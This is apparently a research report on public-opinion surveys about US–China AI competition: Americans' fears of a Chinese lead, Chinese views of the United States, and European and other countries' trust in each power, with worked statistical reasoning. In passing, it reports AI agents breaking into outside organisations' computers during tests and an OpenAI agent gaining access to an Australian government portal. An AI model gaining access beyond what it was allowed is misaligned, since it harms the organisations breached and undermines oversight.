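The belief that China is more advanced in AI is doubtful. Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026) reports that the United States still leads in model capabilities and research, though one specialist it quotes calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". A Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Low confidence in American AI also predates the present rivalry. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier survey in which only a minority of Americans called either country's AI research the best in the world, although the two countries led on almost every measure.

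### Expected attacks and confidence in an American lead

In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans through its probability-based panel with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Two of the questions are relevant to a Chinese lead, one about the danger from other governments and the other about America's prospects.

In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within the next 20 years, with 43 per cent saying very likely and 44 per cent somewhat likely. This belief was common in all the main demographic groups, but opinion on whether AI would improve or worsen national security risks differed by age, sex and party.

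The question behind the 87 per cent figure asked about foreign governments in general, so respondents could have had Russia, Iran or North Korea in mind rather than China. "Attack" could cover anything from a stolen database to a war. A government could also attack with AI without leading in the technology, and a country that dominated AI might never need to attack. Because the question asked about likelihood, someone who expected frequent minor cyberattacks could answer "very likely" without expecting a disaster.

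Only 15 per cent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Semafor compares this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison exaggerates the loss of confidence, because the older question was about the present and the newer one was about a decade ahead, which more people will naturally be unsure about. The other 85 per cent did not necessarily expect China to win.

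Still, the 15 per cent fits Pew's finding that few Americans think their country is ahead now, though it is hard to reconcile with Public First's 51 per cent. Both figures could be right if many Americans believe that the United States leads today and will lose its lead.

Gallup and SCSP repeated the survey online in June 2026 with 3,152 adults. Gallup's summary covers how people use AI, how far they trust it and what training they want, but gives no new figures for attacks or for confidence in an American lead. Both 2025 results therefore predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

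### Polls since the summer of 2026

Several pollsters have since asked Americans how important it is to compete with China, but their published results don't include a question about how bad a Chinese lead would be. These polls cannot show whether the incidents changed the fear that RAND measured, but they show how Americans rank the rivalry against other worries.

In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, slightly under half of US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI. KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) lists five other goals, all of which drew more support. About 8 in 10 adults said the same of keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many said it of protecting workers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to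 value competition with China, but most people in both parties agreed on the importance of human control and protecting workers.

The result for China is close to the 43 per cent who told Pew in June that American leadership was extremely or very important. The questions differ, since a government can compete without leading, but the similar results show no sign that the incidents strengthened or destroyed the wish to beat China.

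The polls also suggest that Americans still want to stay ahead of China even as they have grown more alarmed about AI itself. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In a Politico poll the same month, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were nevertheless split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

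## What Chinese respondents say about the United States and about AI

A few searches in Chinese and English turned up no survey that asked people in China how they would feel about American or Chinese dominance in AI, although American pollsters have asked people how they would feel about a Chinese lead. A seven-country conjoint experiment on who should control advanced AI included Chinese respondents, but such experiments measure which proposals people prefer, not how bad they think an outcome would be. The remaining evidence comes from surveys about the United States in general, China's role in the world, security threats and trust in AI as a technology, so views on AI dominance can only be inferred from it.

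### The United States as a threat and a partner

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the non-profit Carter Center sponsored the only one of these surveys with a random sample. Between 25 April and 16 June 2025, interviewers born in mainland China called randomly generated mobile numbers and interviewed 1,002 adults. The margin of error is 4.1 points, wider than the 3.1 points expected from a simple random sample of that size, because the sample design increased the variance by a factor of 1.77, known as the design effect (3.1 × √1.77 ≈ 4.1).

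Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 17 per cent of Chinese respondents considered the United States a friend of China and 83 per cent did not. Majorities saw conflict with the United States over Taiwan (57 per cent) and economic competition with the United States (55 per cent) as major threats. Yet only 15 per cent wanted Beijing mainly to limit American power, while 23 per cent wanted it mainly to pursue friendly cooperation and 61 per cent wanted it to do each "when appropriate". The popularity of the mixed option is weak evidence of moderation, because it suits almost anyone without a strong view.

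On 12 May, while the interviews were under way, Washington and Beijing announced a trade deal. The share who called the United States a friend rose from 13 per cent before the announcement to 20 per cent after it, and support for friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 per cent. Different people answered before and after, and those who took several calls to reach may differ from those who answered at once, so the deal may not account for the whole change. Still, much of the hostility seems to depend on the state of relations between the two countries.

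The Carter Center and Emory University also run China Pulse, a twice-yearly online survey. A Chinese company recruits respondents from its own panel and uses quotas to match the population by age, sex and region. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report in *Threat and Opportunity* that 61 per cent of 1,428 respondents agreed in July and August 2025 that the United States threatened China's national security. This rose to 73 per cent of 2,506 respondents in a second wave between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. The first wave was a pilot, so differences between the two groups of volunteers may explain part of the increase.

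The researchers then asked respondents who saw a threat where the threat lay. Of these, 83 per cent named Taiwan and 80 per cent named American economic influence, or about 61 and 58 per cent of all respondents. The telephone survey asked different questions but found similar shares, 57 and 55 per cent, which suggests that online recruitment did not greatly distort the result.

In China Pulse, 68 per cent of respondents thought the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation, compared with 75 per cent for trade, 71 per cent for global security and 29 per cent for education. If 73 per cent see a threat and 68 per cent see a common interest in technology, at least 41 per cent (73 + 68 − 100) see both. These respondents are unlikely to see American technology only as something to fear.

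In another brief from the same project, *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) conclude that the Chinese public wants Washington to treat China as an equal trading partner. Zeller told an audience in New York that Chinese people see themselves as "living in a G2 world", with only China and the United States in the top group, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). Someone who holds this view would presumably resent American AI dominance, but might not object to the two powers jointly setting terms for everyone else.

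The third source is the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of the centre's stated aims is to explain China's policy positions abroad, which is a reason to treat its choice of questions with care. Xiao Qian, who co-wrote the survey, describes China as the champion of shared AI. The centre surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports that 78.8 per cent thought the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. Respondents could agree with more than one description of American strategy, but only 13 per cent agreed that Washington wanted healthy competition and 15 per cent that it wanted cooperation for common prosperity.

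The same respondents saw room for cooperation, rating trade highest at 3.31 out of 5, and 47 per cent were optimistic about relations over the next five years. About 85 per cent also supported countermeasures against American tariffs. These views are compatible, since people can distrust a country's intentions and want to trade with it while supporting retaliation against its tariffs.

CISS also tested how much the news affects these attitudes. It gave three groups of respondents positive, neutral or negative reports about trade between the two countries, gave a fourth group nothing to read, and then asked everyone to rate the United States out of 100. The average rating was 41 in the group that read nothing, 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones. Ratings therefore differed by up to 15 points depending on what people had read, and the Chinese state decides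 much of what people in China read about America.

### Whether China should dominate

The telephone survey also asked what role China should play in the world, the closest any of these surveys comes to asking about China's own dominance. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* that 48 per cent preferred a shared leadership role, 41 per cent a dominant one and 11 per cent none. The 7-point lead for shared leadership is within the margin of error once the design effect is included, so the two groups could be equal in size. The margin of error on the gap between two answers to the same question is 1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)/*n*), or 5.8 points when *p* is 0.48, *q* is 0.41 and *n* is 1,002, and the design effect raises it to 7.8.

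Support for a dominant role was higher among women than men (45 to 38 per cent) and among older people. Graduates preferred sharing by 57 to 35 per cent. An online panel with too many young graduates would therefore make the Chinese public look keener on sharing than it is.

Americans differ less from Chinese respondents on their country's global role than they may suppose, although there is a clear difference. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 66 per cent of Americans preferred shared leadership for their own country. The Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* compares the 78 per cent of Americans who say China wants a dominant role with the 41 per cent of Chinese who "agree", but the two groups were answering different questions. The Americans were judging what China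 wants, which most would take to mean its government, while the Chinese were saying what role they thought China should have. A Chinese respondent could believe that Beijing seeks dominance and wish it didn't.

If people who want a dominant role for China don't regard Chinese dominance as a grave harm, at most 59 per cent of Chinese people could have a two-sided fear. But many respondents may not have taken "dominant" to mean imposing terms on others. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that China should be more willing to decide global problems within the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to compromise. At least 18 per cent of all respondents must therefore have wanted both a dominant role and more compromise, which is over two-fifths of the 41 per cent who chose dominance. At most 23 per cent wanted a dominant role and rejected compromise.

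The question also did not mention AI. *Survey of Chinese Public Opinion on International Affairs*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, lists four briefs, on China's global role, the United States, the economy and China's neighbours. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents called technology a very important reason for China's influence, slightly fewer than the 79 per cent who said the same of military power. People who think technology made their country influential probably want it to lead in AI, but it is not known how many would want it to dictate terms.

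### Technology and AI as security threats

CISS asked respondents to score 17 possible threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Four concern AI or rivalry with the United States.

| Threat to China | Average score | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| US–China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
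| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 | 30% |

Of the 17 concerns, strategic competition came first and technological blockade third, just behind a financial crisis. Uncontrolled AI came thirteenth. Chinese respondents were more worried that others would cut their country off from technology than that AI would become uncontrolled.

The blockade item is the best available stand-in for fear of American AI dominance, since Washington's chip controls are a partial blockade. But the item named neither the United States nor AI, so respondents may have thought of jet engines or European restrictions on machinery. Because a blockade is already partly in place, respondents could also find today's controls troublesome and still have no opinion on a future in which American AI gave Washington lasting control over what China can do.

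AI rivalry also seems less prominent to the public than to either government. In the CISS survey, 52 per cent of respondents chose economic and trade interests as what most affects relations between the two countries, and fewer than 8 per cent chose technological competition. These answers depend on the options offered, because export controls on chips involve both trade and technology.

### Trust in AI

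Chinese people trust AI far more than Americans do. In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 87 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted it, against 67 per cent in Brazil, 39 per cent in Germany, 36 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent in the United States. Edelman, a public relations company, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each country between 17 and 27 October 2025 and counted the top four points of a nine-point scale as trust. In China, 54 per cent said they embraced the growing use of AI and 10 per cent rejected it, compared with 17 per cent and 49 per cent in the United States.

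The size of the gap varies between Edelman's surveys. *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), which came out two months before the October survey, put trust at 72 per cent in China and 32 per cent in the United States. The American figure was the same in October, but the Chinese figure was 15 points higher. The gap is therefore somewhere between 40 and 55 points, and differences between online panels can't easily explain even the smaller figure.

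People who report high trust in AI may still be anxious about it. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* notes that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and argues that in such a population optimism and fear can look the same to an observer. A worker who rushes to learn AI tools because she fears losing her job might tell a pollster that she embraces AI. In Edelman's survey, 36 per cent of low-income respondents in China expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 21 per cent of high-income respondents. In the United States, the figures were 65 and 47 per cent respectively.

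Trust in AI also doesn't show how people feel about who controls it, so the Edelman result is consistent with either strong fear of American AI dominance or no fear of it. People who think AI is safe and useful may find American control especially alarming because it could deprive China of something valuable, while those who think AI is dangerous may fear its spread more than any country's lead.

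*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Of these students, 60.7 per cent thought that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between the United States and China, about a quarter thought it would be, and the rest were neutral or unsure. A student could hold the majority view and still want China to win the AI race, or expect AI to be unsafe even with cooperation.

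When the students ranked the risks of AI, they put surveillance first more often than any other risk. They were not asked whose surveillance they had in mind, but the Chinese state is an obvious candidate for students in Beijing. This is the strongest hint in these surveys that some Chinese people fear what their own country might do with AI.

Both findings come from students at China's two most prestigious universities, so they don't describe the Chinese public. The students took part through campus message boards for a small payment, and they answered two and a half years ago, before the break-ins by AI agents and the two governments' talks of 2026. In the telephone survey, graduates supported shared leadership much more than other respondents did, so a sample of elite students probably overstates the public's wish to cooperate.

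### Preference falsification and list experiments

Surveys in China are also subject to preference falsification, a term the economist Timur Kuran coined for misstating one's views out of caution or conformity. Respondents who distrust the government gain nothing by saying so to a stranger, and may think the authorities could trace their answers. Others may feel that criticising national leaders is improper. Both motives inflate reported trust in government.

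A list experiment estimates how much direct questions overstate support, without requiring anyone to reveal an opinion. Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. The control group sees four harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same four plus "I trust the central government". Each person says only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.8, the difference of 0.7 must come from the fifth statement, because random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike. About 70 per cent therefore trust the government. If 90 per cent say they do when asked directly, the direct question overstates trust by an estimated 20 points.

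The method is less precise than asking directly. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error on the 70 per cent is 1.96 × √(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000), or about 8 points, compared with about 2 points for the direct question put to 1,000 people. The method also can't hide the sensitive answer of anyone who agrees with all five statements, and respondents who suspect surveillance may still lower or raise their counts.

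Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018, weeks after the country removed the limit on presidential terms. For one list, respondents said how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Some respondents saw a fifth entry, either the central government or their local government. A separate list covered support for removing the term limit. Nicholson and Huang compare their results with those of a list experiment that the political scientist Wenfang Tang included in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13.

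| Question | Asked directly | List estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in central government (Tang) | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Trust in central government (Nicholson and Huang) | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 points |
| Trust in local government (Nicholson and Huang) | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 points |
| Support for removing the term limit (Nicholson and Huang) | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 points |

Other researchers have found larger gaps online. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, a working paper with four list experiments on support for the regime, estimates gaps of between 16 and 22 points, and Nicholson and Huang cite an online study by Li, Shi and Zhu that found 28. The estimates differ partly because internet panels in China contain too many young and educated people. Nicholson and Huang's 5-point gap for local government could easily be chance, because the margin of error for their list estimate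 of 67 per cent reaches below 50.

Even after these corrections, most respondents trusted the central government. The inflation was greatest for the term limit, the most sensitive subject, where the list estimate turned an apparent majority into a minority. People who adjust their behaviour to impress others, which psychologists call self-monitoring, exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others did. Conformity, as well as fear, therefore seems to inflate reported trust.

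### Whether caution distorts answers about the United States

None of the list experiments described here concerned the United States, so any correction to the figures above would be a guess. Criticising Washington carries no risk in China, and praising it is less risky than criticising the Communist Party. This is why the Chicago Council and the Carter Center asked only about foreign policy. If inflation grows with the sensitivity of the question, as Nicholson and Huang's results suggest, it should be smaller for views of America than for views of China's leaders.

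Some direct evidence also suggests that respondents do not all give the safest answer. Nearly a quarter of the telephone sample wanted mainly friendly cooperation with the United States, though most regarded it as unfriendly. In China Pulse, only 42 per cent of the wealthiest respondents, a small group, called the United States a threat. Such differences would be hard to explain if everyone repeated the official view.

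However, the responses closely match the official position. Beijing accuses Washington of containment and calls for cooperation, and so do most respondents in the CISS survey. Opinion also warmed after the trade deal, when official news presumably softened its tone. People may sincerely believe what state media tell them, and a list experiment could not detect this, because it can reveal opinions that people hide but not where their sincere opinions come from.

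Caution could even have lowered the 41 per cent share who said they wanted a dominant role for China. Chinese officials reject hegemony, so shared leadership is the answer closest to the official position. Patriotic feeling would have raised the share, so the figure may be too high or too low.

The risk of distortion would be much greater in a poll that asked about AI dominance by both countries. Respondents can safely say they fear American dominance, but saying they fear Chinese dominance implies that the Chinese government would abuse its power, which is about as sensitive as saying they distrust the central government. Suppose 40 per cent of people feared both countries' dominance and 35 per cent feared only America's. If 14 per cent of the public hid their fear of China's dominance, as the gap for trust in the central government would suggest, the poll would report that 26 per cent feared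 both and 49 per cent feared only America's. Most people who feared American dominance would then appear to fear only America's, when most of them feared both countries'.

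## Europeans and others faced with American and Chinese AI

People outside the United States and China have no patriotic reason to excuse either country, and in most places they can criticise either with little risk. Their answers about the two powers are therefore easier to compare than those of Americans or Chinese people. However, pollsters have mostly asked them about milder matters than fear of dominance, such as whom they trust to regulate AI, whether they trust foreign companies and whether they want to depend less on foreign technology.

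### Pew's survey of 25 countries

For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, about 1,200 in each, between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them wealthy, and visited them in ten others, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. Australians answered through a probability-based panel. Pew did not survey people in China.

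Respondents said how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The median share with a lot of trust or some trust was 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The median share with not too much trust or none at all was 34 per cent for the EU, 48 per cent for the United States and 60 per cent for China.

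The 25-country medians include the United States, where 44 per cent trusted their own country and 13 per cent trusted China. Across the other 24 countries, the medians are 36 per cent for the United States and 29 per cent for China, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

The EU's lead depends on which countries Pew chose. Ten of the 25 are European, and more people trusted the EU than the United States in all of them except Hungary, where the two were level. Among the other countries, excluding the United States and Canada, more people trusted the United States than the EU in eight of 13, including India, Israel and Brazil.

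People can also distrust a country as a regulator of AI without fearing its dominance. A Swede might think the United States is too lax with AI companies and China is too strict about speech, without expecting either country to dictate terms to Sweden.

### Where people trust China as much or more

More people trusted China than the United States in six of the 24 countries. The gap was 14 points in Mexico, 10 in Indonesia, 9 in Turkey and 7 in South Africa. In Argentina (4 points) and Italy (1 point), the gap may be due to chance. Nigerians trusted the two powers equally, and Kenyans almost equally.

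Interviewers visited people in person in ten countries, including all of these except Italy. Some respondents may answer more politely in person than by telephone, which could raise reported trust in general. But the same interviewer asked about both powers, so politeness would be unlikely to put China ahead of the United States.

Pew's published totals also set limits on how many people distrusted both powers, using the overlap formula applied earlier to fear of two countries.

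| Country | Trust US | Trust China | Distrust US | Distrust China | Distrust both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 30% | 15% | 67% | 82% | 49–67% |
| France | 21% | 17% | 71% | 74% | 45–71% |
| Germany | 33% | 23% | 56% | 65% | 21–56% |
| Poland | 37% | 13% | 52% | 75% | 27–52% |
| Japan | 41% | 7% | 32% | 73% | 5–32% |
| India | 64% | 27% | 17% | 51% | 0–17% |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% | 60% | 44% | 4–44% |
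| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | 33% | 24% | 0–24% |
| Kenya | 62% | 61% | 18% | 19% | 0–18% |
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0–11% |

Distrust of both powers is most common in Australia and France, where close to half of adults or more must hold it. These publics are the likeliest to fear both powers, if any do. In Japan and India, most people distrusted China and at most a third distrusted the United States, which resembles a one-sided fear of China. Nigeria is at the other extreme, since 79 per cent of people there trusted each power, so at least 58 per cent trusted both.

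One possible explanation is that people distrust the nearer power more. India shares a disputed border with China, Japan also has a territorial dispute with China, and Mexico borders the United States. But Canada also borders the United States, and Canadians distrusted China more (70 to 56 per cent), so proximity can't be the whole explanation.

Some of these opinions rest on little knowledge of AI. In Kenya, 49 per cent had heard nothing about AI before the interviewer described it, yet 80 per cent said whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. At least 29 per cent of Kenyans therefore gave an opinion on American regulation of a technology they had heard nothing about. The same calculation gives at least 22 per cent for Nigeria. Most of these people were presumably expressing their view of the United States in general. This is less true of Japan, where 89 per cent had heard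 at least a little about AI. There, 27 per cent were not sure whether they trusted the United States to regulate it, and 20 per cent were not sure about China.

### How politics and age affect trust

In every country surveyed outside the United States, people with a favourable view of America were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. The pattern was similar for China in all 25 countries, and the Turkish figures were 55 and 21 per cent. RAND had inferred that Americans' concern about a Chinese lead came largely from their feelings about China. Pew's results suggest that people elsewhere are similarly influenced by their feelings about China, and also by their feelings about the United States.

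In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left. The gap was widest in Australia, where 53 per cent on the right and 15 per cent on the left trusted it. In Spain the figures were 45 and 21 per cent. Turkey was the only country where people on the left trusted it more, by 30 to 16 per cent. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe also tended to trust the United States more and the EU less. Among people with a favourable opinion of Alternative for Germany, 43 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 per cent of those with an unfavourable one.

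Pew conducted most of its interviews in the first months of President Trump's second term, so many of these respondents may have been judging his government. If so, a European who distrusts the United States under Trump might accept American leadership under another president. Such a person would fear one government rather than any country holding so much power.

Adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China in 19 countries. In Spain, 54 per cent of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21 per cent of the older group. In several countries older people were more likely to say they were not sure, so distrust does not explain the whole gap. Younger adults were also more likely to trust the United States, but in only ten countries. Pew's single survey cannot show whether young people will keep these views as they age.

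People who were more excited than concerned about AI tended to trust every regulator more, whether their own country, the EU, the United States or China. In Brazil, 58 per cent of the excited trusted the United States, compared with 30 per cent of the concerned. In Mexico, 56 per cent of the excited trusted China, compared with 32 per cent of the concerned. People who distrust one power are therefore probably more likely to distrust the other. If the two were unrelated in Germany, multiplying the shares who distrust each power (0.56 × 0.65) would put the share who distrust both at about 36 per cent, so the true share is probably higher.

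Since these interviews, Pew Research Center has reported that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States. If trust in the two countries to regulate AI still follows general opinion of them as closely as it did in 2025, China has probably narrowed the gap and may have overtaken the United States in more than six countries.

### Who is ahead and whose models people trust

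Public First's mid-2026 poll covered 15 countries, not including China, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Dahlkamp reports that majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam joined Americans in naming the United States as the leader in AI. China was the perceived leader in the other 11 countries: Canada, France, Germany, Poland, Britain, Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa.

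Press accounts differ on how many respondents thought China was ahead. The Next Web writes that a "clear majority" in all 11 countries thought so. Dahlkamp claims majorities only for the countries that chose the United States, and Futurism writes only that respondents in 11 countries believed China had surpassed the United States.

The few published percentages make it unlikely that clear majorities in 11 countries named China. In the United States, a quarter of respondents named neither country. If a quarter of Germans did the same, the 23 per cent who named the United States would leave 52 per cent for China, a bare majority. At that rate, China would fall short of half in any country where more than 25 per cent named the United States. Dahlkamp singles out the German figure as low, which suggests that more people named the United States in most of the other countries. The claim of 11 majorities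 could still be right if fewer people in those countries named neither. Without Public First's own tables, it is safer to say that China was the most common answer in 11 countries.

The belief that China is ahead in AI probably alarms people more in some countries than in others. In Poland, France and Canada, at least 70 per cent of Pew's respondents distrusted China to regulate AI, and many people there presumably think a country they distrust is ahead. In Nigeria and Indonesia, most people trusted China to regulate it, so the same belief may cause little alarm.

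Respondents to a Public First survey trusted AI models from their own country most. Japan was the most trusted foreign source, with the United States just behind, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Like the EU in Pew's survey, Japan is not a serious contender to dominate AI, and people may find it easier to trust a country that cannot dictate terms to them. But few people outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese model, so their trust probably reflects Japan's general reputation.

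About 19 per cent of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, far below the shares who distrusted the United States as a regulator. People can try a model for themselves, and most of those who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Public First also found that more than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose geopolitical rivalries. GZERO Media reports that many described scenarios in which AI itself "takes control". People with that fear might see little difference between an American system and a Chinese one.

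### Distrust over personal data

In March 2026 the polling firm Cluster17 questioned 6,698 people in six EU countries for European Pulse, a survey sponsored by the news outlet Politico and the consultancy beBartlet. TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026) reports that 84 per cent did not trust American companies to handle their personal data responsibly and 93 per cent did not trust Chinese ones.

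Since 84 per cent distrusted American companies and 93 per cent distrusted Chinese ones, between 77 per cent (84 + 93 − 100) and 84 per cent must have distrusted both. Between 9 and 16 per cent distrusted only Chinese companies, and at most 7 per cent distrusted only American ones. In Germany, where the totals were 91 and 98 per cent, between 89 and 91 per cent distrusted both.

This is the clearest evidence that a large public distrusts both sides at once, but it is weaker evidence that the public fears dominance by either one.

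The question was about how companies treat individuals. Someone might expect an American company to sell their browsing history to advertisers, or a Chinese one to hand it to the state, and still not mind which country leads in AI. Respondents' distrust may extend to governments, since security laws in both countries may compel companies to give user data to the authorities, but the poll did not ask for their reasons.

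A yes-or-no question about trust also does not measure how bad people think a breach would be. Many Europeans who distrust American companies presumably use their services every day, as most of the doubters Public First surveyed did, and people do not usually accept something they consider catastrophic for the sake of convenience.

Many of the same respondents also lacked confidence in their own country's technology companies to handle data. Only 51 per cent had confidence in them, so about half withheld trust, compared with the 84 per cent who withheld it from American companies. The gap of some 35 points is a better measure of how much being American adds to the distrust than the full 84 per cent.

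The German results depend heavily on the question. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of Germans did not trust the United States to regulate AI. In a Cluster17 survey a year later, 91 per cent did not trust American companies with their data. Opinion of the United States may have worsened in between, but the switch from regulation to data probably explains more of the 35-point difference.

People can also trust a company with data and still fear its country's dominance. A hospital manager in Lyon may believe that an American cloud provider protects her patients' records well, yet worry that a US president could order it to stop serving her hospital.

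### Fear of being cut off

That worry is closer to fear of dominance, because it concerns one government's ability to impose terms on another country. It became more concrete in June 2026, when the Trump administration cut off foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Trindade Pereira writes in *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* that the decision confirmed European fears of a "kill switch", meaning a foreign government's power to shut off a service that hospitals or armed forces rely on. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed rules that would effectively bar non-European companies from public contracts in the most sensitive sectors, such as defence and healthcare.

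Eurobarometer, the EU's own polling programme, asked whether people wanted to rely less on technology from outside the EU, such as American and Chinese products. The results that Trindade Pereira describes do not include a question about how likely or harmful a cut-off would be. Support for relying less on outside technology was highest in Sweden, at 88 per cent, followed by Germany, Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg at 87 per cent. Johan Linåker, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, links the strength of feeling in Denmark to American threats against Greenland, a Danish territory. Some Danes may therefore want independence because they fear American dominance in general.

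People were less willing to pay for independence. In Denmark, 76 per cent said they would switch to an EU-based provider even at a higher cost, as did 73 per cent in Sweden and Croatia. In Bulgaria and the Czech Republic 45 per cent said so, and in Estonia 35 per cent. Linåker's explanation is that people in some eastern European countries see digital services as a commodity and have other priorities.

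In Denmark, 87 per cent want less dependence and 76 per cent are willing to pay for it, so at least 63 per cent must hold both views, and at least 11 per cent want less dependence but did not agree to pay. The 63 per cent may overstate real willingness to pay, because the question named no price and people who accept an unspecified cost in a survey may refuse an actual bill. Younger people and men were more willing to switch. The main factors that would encourage switching were greater security and reliability, especially in Greece, where 68 per cent named them. These answers may reflect fear of a cut-off, but any careful customer would also want security and reliability.

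In March 2026, YouGov asked more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland about replacing American data storage, video calls, email and payment services with European ones (Scott, 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). Just over 60 per cent thought it a good idea, 13 per cent thought it a bad idea, and 25 per cent did not know.

Respondents were much less sure that replacement was realistic. Across the five countries, 40 per cent thought it was and 41 per cent thought it was not. Germans were the most doubtful, with 51 per cent calling it unrealistic, although only 12 per cent thought it a bad idea. In France, 45 per cent thought it realistic and 32 per cent unrealistic. Poles were the least committed, with about half calling it a good idea and 38 per cent having no opinion.

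The 41 per cent who think replacing American services is unrealistic matter because dependence on those services would give Washington leverage to impose terms. Scott does not report how many of them also support replacement. About 60 per cent of all respondents do, so the share holding both views could be anywhere between 1 and 41 per cent.

Neither poll shows whether Europeans fear one power more than the other. Eurobarometer's question grouped American and Chinese technology together, and YouGov asked only about American services, which Europeans use far more than Chinese ones. A strong wish to replace American services might reflect distrust of the United States in particular or a dislike of relying on anyone. Asking half the sample about American services and the other half about Chinese ones would help separate these explanations. The services YouGov listed also predate the AI boom,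 so fear of dependence on AI could be stronger or weaker than these figures suggest.

### Australia and Singapore

Australia had one of the highest levels of distrust towards both powers in Pew's survey, and more recent polling suggests that Australians now see less difference between them. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, asks Australians each year how far they trust various countries to act responsibly in the world. Its *Trust in China* (2026) reports that 28 per cent trusted China in 2026, up from 20 per cent a year earlier and three points below the figure for the United States.

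More Australians now have no trust at all in the United States (38 per cent) than in China (29 per cent), according to the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026). Japan was trusted by 89 per cent, which supports the idea that people who trust Japanese AI models are mainly judging the country.

The Lowy question does not mention AI, but Australians gave similar answers about China in both surveys in 2025. About 20 per cent trusted it to act responsibly in the world, and 15 per cent told Pew they trusted it to regulate AI. If the two attitudes have continued to move together, trust in China on AI has probably risen too, though it would still be a minority view.

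Singaporeans also appear not to trust either power very much, though their country trades heavily with both. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a report from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes a national online survey on who should oversee AI. Respondents trusted their own government, universities and armed forces, but had low confidence not only in the United States and China but also in international organisations.

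All of these polls took place before September 2026, when it became public that an OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government portal, so they can't show whether the incident changed how Australians see American AI. Two-thirds of Australians already distrusted the United States to regulate AI, so a new poll might find more change in how strongly people distrust it than in how many do. The Lowy Institute's four-point scale could measure that change because it separates people with little trust from those with none.

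## Trust in one's own government and companies

The most obvious reason for an American to fear American AI dominance as well as Chinese dominance is that they distrust the American government or American companies. Pollsters have measured people's distrust of their own governments and companies in many countries.

### Trust in one's own country to regulate AI

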